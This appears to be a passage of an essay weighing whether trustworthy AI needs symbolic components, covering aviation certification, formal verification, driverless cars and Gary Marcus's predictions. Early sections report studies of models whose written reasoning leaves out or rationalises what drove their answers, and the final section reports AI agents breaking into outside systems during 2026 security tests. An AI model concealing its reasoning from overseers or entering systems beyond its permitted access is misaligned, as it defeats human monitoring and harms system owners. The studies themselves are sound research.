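Many language models write out intermediate steps that give a readable account of their decisions. If this account were also faithful, it could make symbolic traces unnecessary. Yang objects that the steps are outputs too. An auditor can reject a bad step but can't follow it back to the computation that produced it.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models mention what influenced their answers. They added cues to the prompts of multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a cue had affected the answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. R1 still left out a known influence in about two cases out of five.

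A model may also acknowledge some kinds of influence more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 received hints with 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting any cues. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, ten times each. In one pair, the questions were whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both. It reasoned correctly about the two hemispheres for the first question, but for the second it argued that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of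 each other. Either argument might convince someone who saw only one of the questions.

Such contradictions were systematic in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. R1's low figure is compatible with the result from Chua and Evans, because they counted only cases in which something had swayed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including the many where nothing pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the contradictions may instead arise because a change of wording leads a model to recall different facts. But they found signs of the bias in the models' internal states before the reasoning began, which suggests that at least some of the arguments were rationalisations.

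These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may report what influenced their answers more fully, but they may also write out less of their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

A symbolic trace is therefore the better explanation of the step that the rules carry out, because it doesn't depend on the model describing itself accurately. Written reasoning can cover the earlier steps, such as how the bank's network arrived at an income of $2,000, but it isn't guaranteed to be true. The bank could instead have the model quote the line of the payslip it took the figure from. The quotation might not reveal what caused the error, but a clerk could check it against the payslip.

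## Certification of safety-critical systems

Regulators must approve an aircraft's software before passengers depend on it. Supporters of neurosymbolic AI argue that regulators want evidence that software meets stated requirements. In ordinary code, engineers can link each requirement to the lines that implement it. A trained network has no such lines, so supporters conclude that AI must have symbolic parts to be certified. Aviation's main software standard does require roughly this kind of linking, but the conclusion follows only if regulators will accept no other kind of evidence.

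### From a requirement to a line of code

The standard DO-178C is the main document that American, European and Canadian authorities use to approve software for commercial aircraft, according to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023). It assigns software to one of five levels based on how serious the effects of a failure could be: A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) and E (no effect on safety). The more serious levels require more evidence.

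Suppose one requirement is to warn the crew when fuel falls below 500 kg. Engineers break it into smaller requirements, such as which sensor to read and how often, and a programmer writes a line of code that compares the reading with 500. Reviewers can trace the link between the requirement and the line in both directions. If a line serves no requirement, someone has to justify it or remove it. Engineers also measure which code their tests have run, so the warning would show up as untested if no test had fuel below 500 kg.

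Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a neural network fits this process badly because nobody can link its weights to requirements. Measuring structural coverage is also pointless, because every input uses all the units to some degree, so a single test can score 100%. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) tried to fit a sign-reading network into the process at level C. It treated the trained network as the detailed requirements, used tests to show that the network met the higher-level requirements, and left out structural coverage as unrepresentative.

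The US Federal Aviation Administration agrees about the problem. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* notes that designers normally justify each level of requirements by the level above, but that with a learned system "those links are broken". This matters most for behaviour that nobody intended. A reviewer who found a line of code that cut the engines at exactly 12,345 feet would ask which requirement it served. A neural network could have a similar flaw in its weights, and nobody would find it by reading them.

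### Three billion hours

Engineers could try to make up for the missing links by testing more. For a large airliner, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

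e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ.

When λ is one in a billion, T is about three billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to log that many hours. A single failure during the test would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours. The result would apply only to the version of the software tested, in conditions like those of the test.

This calculation is the same whether or not the software is a neural network. Hand-written code couldn't pass such a test either, and DO-178C doesn't require it to. Engineers rely instead on reviews, traceability and coverage. The advantage of ordinary code is that people can examine more than its behaviour.

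Testing is more useful for less critical functions. The usual limit for a major failure is one in 100,000 hours, which takes about 300,000 hours of failure-free testing to support. For a minor failure, the limit is one in 1,000 hours, and 3,000 hours of testing are enough. Regulators have so far considered machine learning mainly for functions in this range, though they cite limited experience and a lack of accepted methods as their reasons.

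### What regulators require in 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants applicants to provide "learning assurance". They have to show that the training data represent the conditions of use, record how they got from raw data to the final model, test the model on separate data, and quantify how well it generalises. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific regulators in September that the effort should be proportionate to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system.

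According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's latest guidance, engineers define the conditions the system is built to handle, and EASA treats this definition as a "proxy" for traceability, replacing the link from requirement to code. Although engineers can't identify which rule produced an output, they can determine whether the aircraft was in conditions for which they have evidence.

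In June, EASA (2026) extended its proposed guidance to symbolic AI and reinforcement learning. According to the blog post, EASA distinguishes between systems that draw their own inferences from a store of knowledge and traditional programs in which a person wrote every rule into the code. The first kind needs new forms of assurance, including evidence that its knowledge is correct and complete. A reasoning engine like Cyc would therefore raise many of the same certification questions as a neural network. Conventional avionics software is easier to certify because it is explicit, limited and thoroughly reviewed, and using symbols doesn't by itself give a system those properties.

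None of this guidance is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency still had to respond to comments on them. A second proposal will apply the rules to particular areas of aviation. In *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the trade publisher Halldale, EASA said it would at first limit how critical an AI system's function could be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, called "black box" systems unsuitable for such uses if nobody can understand or track their decision-making. A rule to that effect would come much closer to supporting the neurosymbolic argument, but so far it is only the pilots' position.

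The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for networks that don't change in service, because those regulations specify what a system must achieve rather than how. The guidance on how to prove compliance is what needs to change. In one early project, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The function was at level D, and the pilot could ignore the advice. Collins submitted the network's design, the conditions it was meant for, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance. The network received no relaxation of the usual standards, but it didn't need a symbolic reasoner either. (Testers presumably had the old algorithm's answers to compare it with, which most networks that interpret images don't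 have.)

The two agencies hope to share a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing. According to their 2025 presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, the first edition is limited to level C and below and to models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The target date was June 2026, but the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft due by 31 December.

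Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and not enough on the finished product. The FAA wants measurements such as the expected error, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. Paul, Prince and colleagues developed another approach for the FAA, based on three "overarching properties" that are defined without reference to lines of code: the intended behaviour must be right, the system must behave as intended, and anything extra in the system must do no unacceptable harm.

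ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, extends existing road-vehicle safety standards to AI. It doesn't prescribe a type of AI, but it requires manufacturers to set safety requirements for the AI system, manage its data, and argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The EU AI Act does not require neurosymbolic components. Its requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in many regulated products. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to aircraft and cars, but authorities must take its high-risk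 requirements into account when they write the rules for each sector. *Article 109* (2024) establishes this obligation for motor vehicles.

These rules and drafts all call for evidence, and none requires symbolic components. But EASA will not at first accept machine learning in items at level A or B, and the committee writing the joint standard has not agreed on guidance for those levels. For now, an aircraft's most critical functions have to run on conventional software. This supports the whole-system reading in aviation, but only until there is an accepted way to assure a neural network at those levels.

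### Monitors that take over

One way to use a neural network without fully certifying it is a design often called a simplex architecture. The network controls an aircraft most of the time, while a small program called the monitor checks for danger. If the situation is about to become unsafe, the monitor switches control to a simple backup controller.

Suppose a network flies a drone that must not cross a boundary. The drone is flying towards the boundary at 20 metres per second, can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, and takes half a second to begin braking. It travels 10 metres before it brakes and another 40 while braking (20² ÷ (2 × 5)), so the monitor must switch from the network to braking at least 50 metres from the boundary. Engineers can prove that this rule keeps the drone inside without knowing anything about the network, as long as the measurements are accurate and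 the brakes work as assumed.

The monitor counts as a symbolic component here because it applies a rule to the task itself and can overrule the network. It is good evidence for the whole-system reading and requires no symbols inside the network.

Using a simple program to monitor a neural network and switch to a safe backup works only if the program can recognise danger. A drone's distance from a boundary is easy to calculate, but a monitor for a network that reads runway signs would also have to read the signs, which might require another network. A safe backup also has to exist. Stopping is often an option for a car, but not for an airliner in flight.

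Regulators haven't yet decided how much credit to give for such designs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not let developers assure a network to a lower level just because it is part of a larger system. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports on a three-year American project that assessed monitors and other methods, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

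### Proving things about the network itself

The other technical route is to verify the network directly. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its original logic was a table of more than two gigabytes, too big for much certified hardware. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, which together took up less than three megabytes. They then had to show that the networks would not give dangerous advice.

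Testing could cover only a finite number of encounters. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University instead used a solver called Reluplex to check whole ranges of inputs at once. Each network had 300 hidden units, and each unit output its total if that was positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). Fixing which units are on and which are off reduces the network to linear equations. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the solver can't check them one by one. It splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to, and can rule out huge numbers of patterns together.

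Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks could never report no conflict when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within the range of speeds and distances that Katz and colleagues specified. When checking some other properties, it either found inputs that violated them or ran out of time.

A network that never gives one kind of bad advice might still let two aircraft collide after a series of reasonable-looking instructions. In 2019, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer combined networks modelled on aircraft collision-avoidance systems with equations for how aircraft move, and calculated every position the aircraft could reach. They proved some of the systems safe, but when they loosened the assumed limits on how the aircraft could move, unsafe encounters became possible.

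These proofs weaken the argument that certifiable AI must contain symbolic components. The solver is symbolic, but it can run before the aircraft flies, and the finished system can use the network without it. If regulators accepted such a proof for a critical function, that would count against both the whole-system reading and the built-in one.

Engineers can also use a mixed design, proving the network safe for most inputs and keeping the original table for the rest. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents safety nets as a way to make networks certifiable by design.

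Such properties are hard to check in large networks. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and a 300-unit network is tiny compared with a large language model. Defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels is also much harder than defining a collision between two aircraft.

### Guarantees for more general AI

The American military research agency DARPA has backed neurosymbolic AI since 2022, when it announced a programme called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning. The programme's premise is that many weaknesses of machine learning come from its failure to use background knowledge, and that hybrids could be more robust and easier to assure. It funds hybrid algorithms and methods for judging whether they are trustworthy, with autonomous surveillance of a city as a demonstration. DARPA's support shows that a major funder takes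 the neurosymbolic argument seriously, but it isn't evidence that only hybrids can be assured.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, proposed a more ambitious approach with three parts. A world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, predicts the consequences of each action. A safety specification defines which consequences are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification or the probability of a violation is below some limit.

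Julian and Kochenderfer's work is a small example of the same scheme. Their world model was the equations of motion, their specification was that the aircraft must not collide, and their verifier calculated the reachable positions. The AI can be an ordinary neural network, so the proposal doesn't support the reading that symbolic components must be built into the AI itself. But it does require explicit, checkable mathematics for any strong guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues think very capable AI will need such guarantees, because tests can't show how it will behave in situations nobody has tried.

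Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, whereas the threats that worry people are in the physical world. To prove that an AI will never help cause a pandemic, somebody would need a model of biology and human behaviour far more accurate than any that exists, and detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson also doubted that AI would solve the modelling problem in time, and pointed out that a guarantee about a physical machine no longer holds if someone modifies it.

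I think these objections are strong against guarantees for an AI that acts freely in the world.

They matter less for narrow systems, such as two aircraft in open sky, where engineers understand the physics well and a cautious model can overestimate the danger.

### Driverless cars

Cars provide a much larger record of AI in safety-critical use, and the leading companies have made different choices about explicit rules.

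Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving technology, published a set of formal rules in 2017 called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule gives the distance a car must keep from the car in front:

distance = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B.

Here v is the following car's speed, u is the speed of the car in front, t is the following car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The following car then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, t is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the minimum safe gap is about 40 metres. Software can apply this rule to any manoeuvre a learned planner proposes.

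The proof that a car following this rule won't hit the one in front applies only if its assumptions are true. If the front car hits a wall, it stops faster than B allows. If the cameras misjudge the gap by 15 metres, the program may approve a distance that is too short.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, relies heavily on learned models. In December 2025 it described a large model that passes on explicit descriptions of objects and road layout as well as learned vectors, with a separate layer in the car that checks the routes the model generates. Tesla has gone furthest towards a single network. It says the version of its driving software released widely in 2024 replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets with a network trained to go from camera images to controls.

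| | Role of explicit rules | Record in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Separate check on a learned model's routes | 127 million miles without a human driver by September |
| Mobileye | Formal safety rules applied to planned movements | Mostly driver assistance, with a person responsible |
| Tesla | Few, in the driving software itself | Mostly supervised driving, plus a small taxi service that began in June with staff on board |

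Waymo has the best evidence of safety. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles, its researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would be expected to have in the same areas. Even 127 million miles are too few to show whether its cars also cause fewer deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so by the calculation above, a system would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower.

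In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. The failure persisted even though the rule is easy to state, and Waymo recalled its software. In October 2025 the American road-safety regulator opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights. The two companies' counts aren't comparable, because Tesla's software was in far more cars and a human driver was supposed to intervene.

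These records are also weak evidence about symbolic components for other reasons. Waymo's cars use laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, follow detailed maps, and operate in areas the company has chosen, while Tesla relies on cameras and sells its software for use almost anywhere. Supervised mileage reflects the combined performance of the driver and the software, and the companies report crashes differently. To measure what the explicit checks add, a company would have to run the same driving model through the same simulated trips with and without them.

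## How the predictions made since 2019 have turned out

Dated predictions offer another check on the neurosymbolic thesis, besides driving records, which can't isolate what explicit rules contribute. In 2020 Marcus predicted that AI systems without detailed, structured models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right but never becoming dependable. He also thought that transformers were unlikely to get round this problem unless they were supplemented. Anyone can check whether later models still make GPT-2's mistakes, although this can't confirm a prediction about "forever".

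### Fifteen prompts

GPT-2's mistakes were easy to collect. It answered that there were seventeen frogs on a log that held seven, and that there were five trophies on a table after a prompt put two there and then added another. In August 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis published similar failures by GPT-3, a model with about a hundred times as many weights. In one, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" after a prompt in which someone with a bad cold accidentally added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drank it.

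The blogger Scott Alexander replied in June 2022 with *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*. He described a cycle in which Marcus finds trivial tasks that a new model fails, a bigger model does them a year or two later, and Marcus finds slightly harder ones. He tested a newer version of GPT-3 on 15 of the failed prompts. It got between five and seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked, and he gave it 4.5 out of six on those the original GPT-3 had failed. It correctly answered that there were three trophies and that the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. It still had a lawyer wear a bathing suit to court, though it now added that this would not normally be appropriate.

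Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only the questions that the older models got wrong, so he could not see whether the new version had become worse at others. If two versions each answered any given question correctly half the time, the second would get about half of the first one's failures right, which would look like an improvement from zero to 50%. When Davis reran the whole set of GPT-3 questions, he found fewer absurd answers and some new correct ones, but also some answers that had become worse.

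Size may not have caused the improvement either. Alexander called the newer GPT-3 bigger, but Marcus identified the current version as InstructGPT, and the largest InstructGPT that OpenAI described had the same 175 billion weights as GPT-3. OpenAI had trained it further on written instructions and people's ratings of its answers. GPT-2 failed the dry-cleaning prompt, GPT-3 failed it with a hundred times as many weights, and the version with the extra training got it right. One prompt is weak evidence when the answers are partly random, but this result is roughly the opposite of "size solves flubs". It also doesn't help the case for symbols, because nobody had added any to the model.

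Soon after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a reader gave it all 15 prompts, and it answered every one correctly. The prompts were famous by then, so they may have been in its training data, or OpenAI may have trained it specifically on them. Marcus had warned about this, since OpenAI keeps its training data secret. However, his 2020 articles paired the prompts with wrong answers, and OpenAI said that most of GPT-4's data ended in September 2021, before Alexander published better answers. Another user reworded a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well. That test was very small, but memorisation is unlikely to explain later models' success on thousands of new problems.

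### Fixed examples and persistent classes

Marcus replied to Alexander the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He accepted that the models had improved and were more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he said they still had general problems with biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, with keeping track of objects and people, and with lapses into irrelevance. Davis had just got a wrong answer from GPT-3 with an example that he and Marcus had used before. He told it that Sally's cow had died yesterday, asked when the cow would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step". GPT-3 answered that it would take a few hours to bury the cow and nine months for a new one to be born.

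Making the claim about a class of errors is reasonable, because a model can learn one answer without learning anything general. But if a class is permanently hard for neural networks, someone should be able to build a benchmark on which scores stay low, even with new questions. Scores on the candidate benchmarks keep rising. Models failed on disguised block puzzles in 2022, but by 2025 their successors planned well with random names, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to over 95% in eighteen months. Marcus also expected that GPT-4 might take three paragraphs to break where GPT-3 took one. If errors keep getting harder to find, the error rate in ordinary use is probably falling, which matters for reliability even if the rate never reaches zero.

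In his reply, he made an exception for large language models "hybridized with symbolic systems", and gave Jurassic-X, a model from the company AI21, as an example. This exception has become more important since chatbots gained the ability to search the web and run Python, because only their successes with those tools switched off still count against him.

Alexander doubted that such errors show that a model lacks some faculty. He asked a five-year-old the same kind of questions, and the child scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. Nobody concludes from mistakes like these that five-year-olds lack a world model.

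Alexander had also bet a reader called Vitor that image generators would stop assigning properties to the wrong objects within three years. He guessed that a DALL-E 3 would manage this by being "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different". He claimed victory after three months, which many readers disputed, and again in 2025, when an OpenAI model handled all the test prompts. His prediction came true, but it is less clear that scale alone was the reason. DALL-E 3 followed prompts much better, and OpenAI attributed much of the gain to training on more detailed captions.

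After Marcus's reply, Alexander put probabilities on five forecasts.

| Alexander's forecast (2022) | His probability | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A deep-learning language model far better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission, before 2030 | 97% | True in substance |
| One that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old, before 2030 | 66% | Probably true |
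| The first AGI will descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open |
| It will also do without a deliberate shift to Marcus's kind of neurosymbolic system | 66% | Open |
| It will need no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | Open |

Only the fourth forecast bears on the thesis, and people may never agree on whether it came true. If a coding agent's tools and permission rules count as the kind of system Marcus meant, Alexander could lose on this forecast because of a product whose central network nobody redesigned.

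### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Critics most often quote the title of an essay Marcus published in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. In it, he warned that scaling laws, the steady improvements that come from adding data and computing power, were only observations and might not last. In a May 2026 post reproduced by traeai, Marcus complained that people misremember the essay as a claim about AI's upper limits. He said he had argued that scaling pure language models would not lead to AGI and that developers would have to start including symbolic tools. He judged the essay's substance "100% correct" and cited Claude Code.

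He had been slightly more modest in early 2025, when Marcus wrote that the essay "didn't anticipate" how well a system like Deep Research might work. (Deep Research is an OpenAI product that searches the web at length and writes a report.)

The essay was largely right about what developers would do. Besides training ever larger networks on ever more text, they added tools and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. This doesn't prove that scaling alone would have failed, since companies take the cheapest route they can find, but people who said in 2022 that only scaling was left to do were wrong. The title was a poor prediction, because anyone who took it literally and expected progress to stall would have been wrong every year since. Gains from reinforcement learning are gains for deep learning, because it adjusts the weights of the same neural network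 by the same kind of procedure.

Some of Marcus's later claims became outdated even sooner. In February, Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into a premise he had long thought unlikely to succeed. That spring, Marcus (2025) quoted a study in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* in which language models fell well short on Olympiad-level mathematics and often couldn't tell a sound proof from a flawed one. The study described the models it tested fairly, but by July two companies had models that wrote gold-medal proofs in plain English.

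In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 to widespread disappointment, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "totally screwed up" the launch. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, wrote in Fortune that the backlash was validating Marcus. The poor reception of one product was weak evidence of the technology's limits, and models improved greatly over the following year.

### The bets

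Marcus has been more willing than most commentators to bet money on his views. In 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. For Musk to win, an AI would have to manage at least three of five tasks, which included understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus started with $100,000 (Marcus, 2022), and the stake grew to $500,000. Two years later Musk guessed that AI would soon be smarter than any single human, and Marcus offered a larger bet in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*.

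| Bet or offer | What Marcus bet | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To Musk, 2022 | No AGI by 2029 | Musk did not take it up |
| To Alexander, 2022 | With full access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many reasoning failures within a day | Alexander declined because he expected the same |
| To Musk, 2024 | No AI superior to humans by the end of 2025 | Musk did not take it up, and Marcus would have won |
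| With Miles Brundage, December 2024 | AI will manage fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Still running |

Only the last is a real bet. Marcus and Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published the terms together in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* The loser will give money to charity, $2,000 if it is Marcus and $20,000 if it is Brundage. At those odds Brundage should want the bet only if he is more than 91% sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000). A panel of judges will decide. Each task may use about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, and ten separate specialised systems would not count.

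The tasks are to:

- follow a new film without inventing anything
- answer questions about a new novel reliably
- write newspaper-quality obituaries without obvious hallucinations
- master almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- build bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines, reliably, for someone who isn't an expert
- write Pulitzer-quality books
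- write Oscar-quality screenplays
- make Nobel-quality discoveries
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The books, screenplays and discoveries must come with little or no human involvement.

Brundage can lose two of the ten tasks and still win the bet. Proof translation looks achievable given AI's mathematical results in 2026, although the judges would require success on all 20 papers, drawn from different fields. If they reject the books and the screenplays, which are matters of taste, he has to win the other eight tasks. The five tasks that require accuracy as well as skill may decide the bet. One of these is writing legal briefs, where a single invented case would spoil the work.

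Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* records that forecasters on the website gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in January 2025. On the same page, they gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030, which suggests that they expected him to lose his original wager with Musk. Those forecasts are now almost two years old. Whoever wins, the result won't settle whether AI needs symbols, because the terms allow a system of any design.

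### A count of 2,218 claims

In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, the developer davegoldblatt extracted 2,218 claims from 474 posts on Marcus's newsletter and used language models to score each against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. More of the checkable claims were right than wrong, and Marcus's specific, technical claims did best.

The developer gave more detail in a forum discussion that frontpage reproduces. The evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucination and contradicted 41% of 63 claims that AI was a financial bubble. Claims about deep learning hitting a wall did worst, and Marcus made them more often as evidence against them built up.

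These percentages are much less informative than they look. Claude scored all 2,218 claims using its own judgement and stored the verdicts without reasons or sources, so nobody can check why it marked a particular claim as supported. ChatGPT separately and more cautiously checked 164 themes using AI companies' documents, which are not a neutral source on a critic of those companies. No person verified the verdicts. The developer conceded all this and called the result closer to a first draft than a final verdict.

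The choice of which claims to count matters even more. One claim counted as supported is that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Others are opinions, or repeat a point from an earlier post. A critic could be right about many details and wrong about the conclusion they were meant to support, and a percentage would not show this. The count also leaves out the GPT-2 prediction and the *Nautilus* essay, because the newsletter only began in May 2022.

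### Hallucination

Marcus's most successful prediction was that language models would keep making things up. In 2022 he said he would be very surprised if GPT-4 did not share its predecessors' basic unreliability. He later made seven predictions for 2024 and marked all of them correct. One was that nobody would find a robust solution to hallucination that year, and nobody has found one yet.

Measured hallucination rates depend heavily on the test. The testing company Artificial Analysis has a benchmark of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate is based only on the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 88% in late 2025, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 50% in February 2026. These rates differ from the error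 rates a user would see because they leave out the questions the model answers correctly. A model that answers half the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50% gives wrong answers to a quarter of the questions. The company Vectara tests models on an easier task, summarizing a document without adding anything the document doesn't support. Several leading reasoning models still had error rates above 10% on the harder version of this test that Vectara introduced in late 2025. The best models of late 2026 are newer than all of these.

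Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers reward hallucination. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of an answer still gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, so it scores best by always guessing. OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, gave an example in which a ranking by accuracy would put the model with more wrong answers first. On one set of factual questions, its model o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75%, while a small version of GPT-5 was right 22% of the time, wrong 26%, and declined to answer the rest.

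Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points. A model that is 50% sure would lose a point on average by guessing, so it does better to say that it doesn't know.

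Kalai and colleagues explain the errors partly by scoring, but they also show that some are hard to avoid in the initial training. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then after this stage a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, because an isolated date has no pattern to learn. But a wrong answer does no harm if the system withholds it. Kalai and colleagues observe that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a list of stored answers and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else.

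That program is purely symbolic, and on the few questions it can answer, it is more trustworthy than any language model. But its refusal to answer any others protects users as much as its symbols do, and a network can also learn to refuse, as the small GPT-5 did. So although Marcus correctly predicted that hallucination would persist, the lack of symbolic components is not the only plausible cause. If better scoring brought the hallucination rate down to a known and acceptable level without a database, the whole-system reading would lose some of its best evidence.

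### Twenty-seven hours at even odds

METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete tasks, mostly software work with checkable answers, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR estimated that this time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. A forecast that language models would go on resembling GPT-2 was therefore wrong, since GPT-2 could not complete even a task that takes a person a few minutes.

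The figure is much weaker evidence about trust, because METR sets the horizon at the task length where a model succeeds half the time. Few people would give an agent control of a database if it had a 50% chance of doing the job properly. METR also publishes horizons for an 80% success rate. The best model of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. If the ratio between the two horizons in late 2026 is within the range set by these models, 27 hours at 50% corresponds to between two and a half and seven hours at 80%.

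Even an 80% success rate is low for work that matters. It means odds of four to one, which the March 2025 model reached on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, so its odds of success rose roughly in proportion as tasks got shorter. If a model with a 27-hour horizon followed that pattern, it would reach a 99% success rate, or odds of 99 to one, on tasks of about 16 minutes (27 hours ÷ 99). If it followed the pattern of Claude Opus 4.5, whose success rate rose more slowly as tasks got shorter, it would reach that rate only on tasks of less than a minute. These estimates extrapolate well beyond what METR can measure accurately, but they show how a model can do days of work and still be unreliable on 15-minute tasks.

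Someone therefore has to check the results. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human review became the bottleneck. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object more broadly that high benchmark scores are not the same as flexibility in the real world. METR's own caution about 50% success supports them on reliability, but it doesn't show that symbolic components are what's missing, and the agents METR tests already use symbolic tools.

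### Agents that entered real systems

In 2026, AI agents from several companies got into real computer systems during security tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems, and Meta and Google confirmed incidents of their own. The agents may have had a poor model of their situation, as premise 2 of Marcus's argument suggests, or they may have understood it well enough and pursued the wrong goal.

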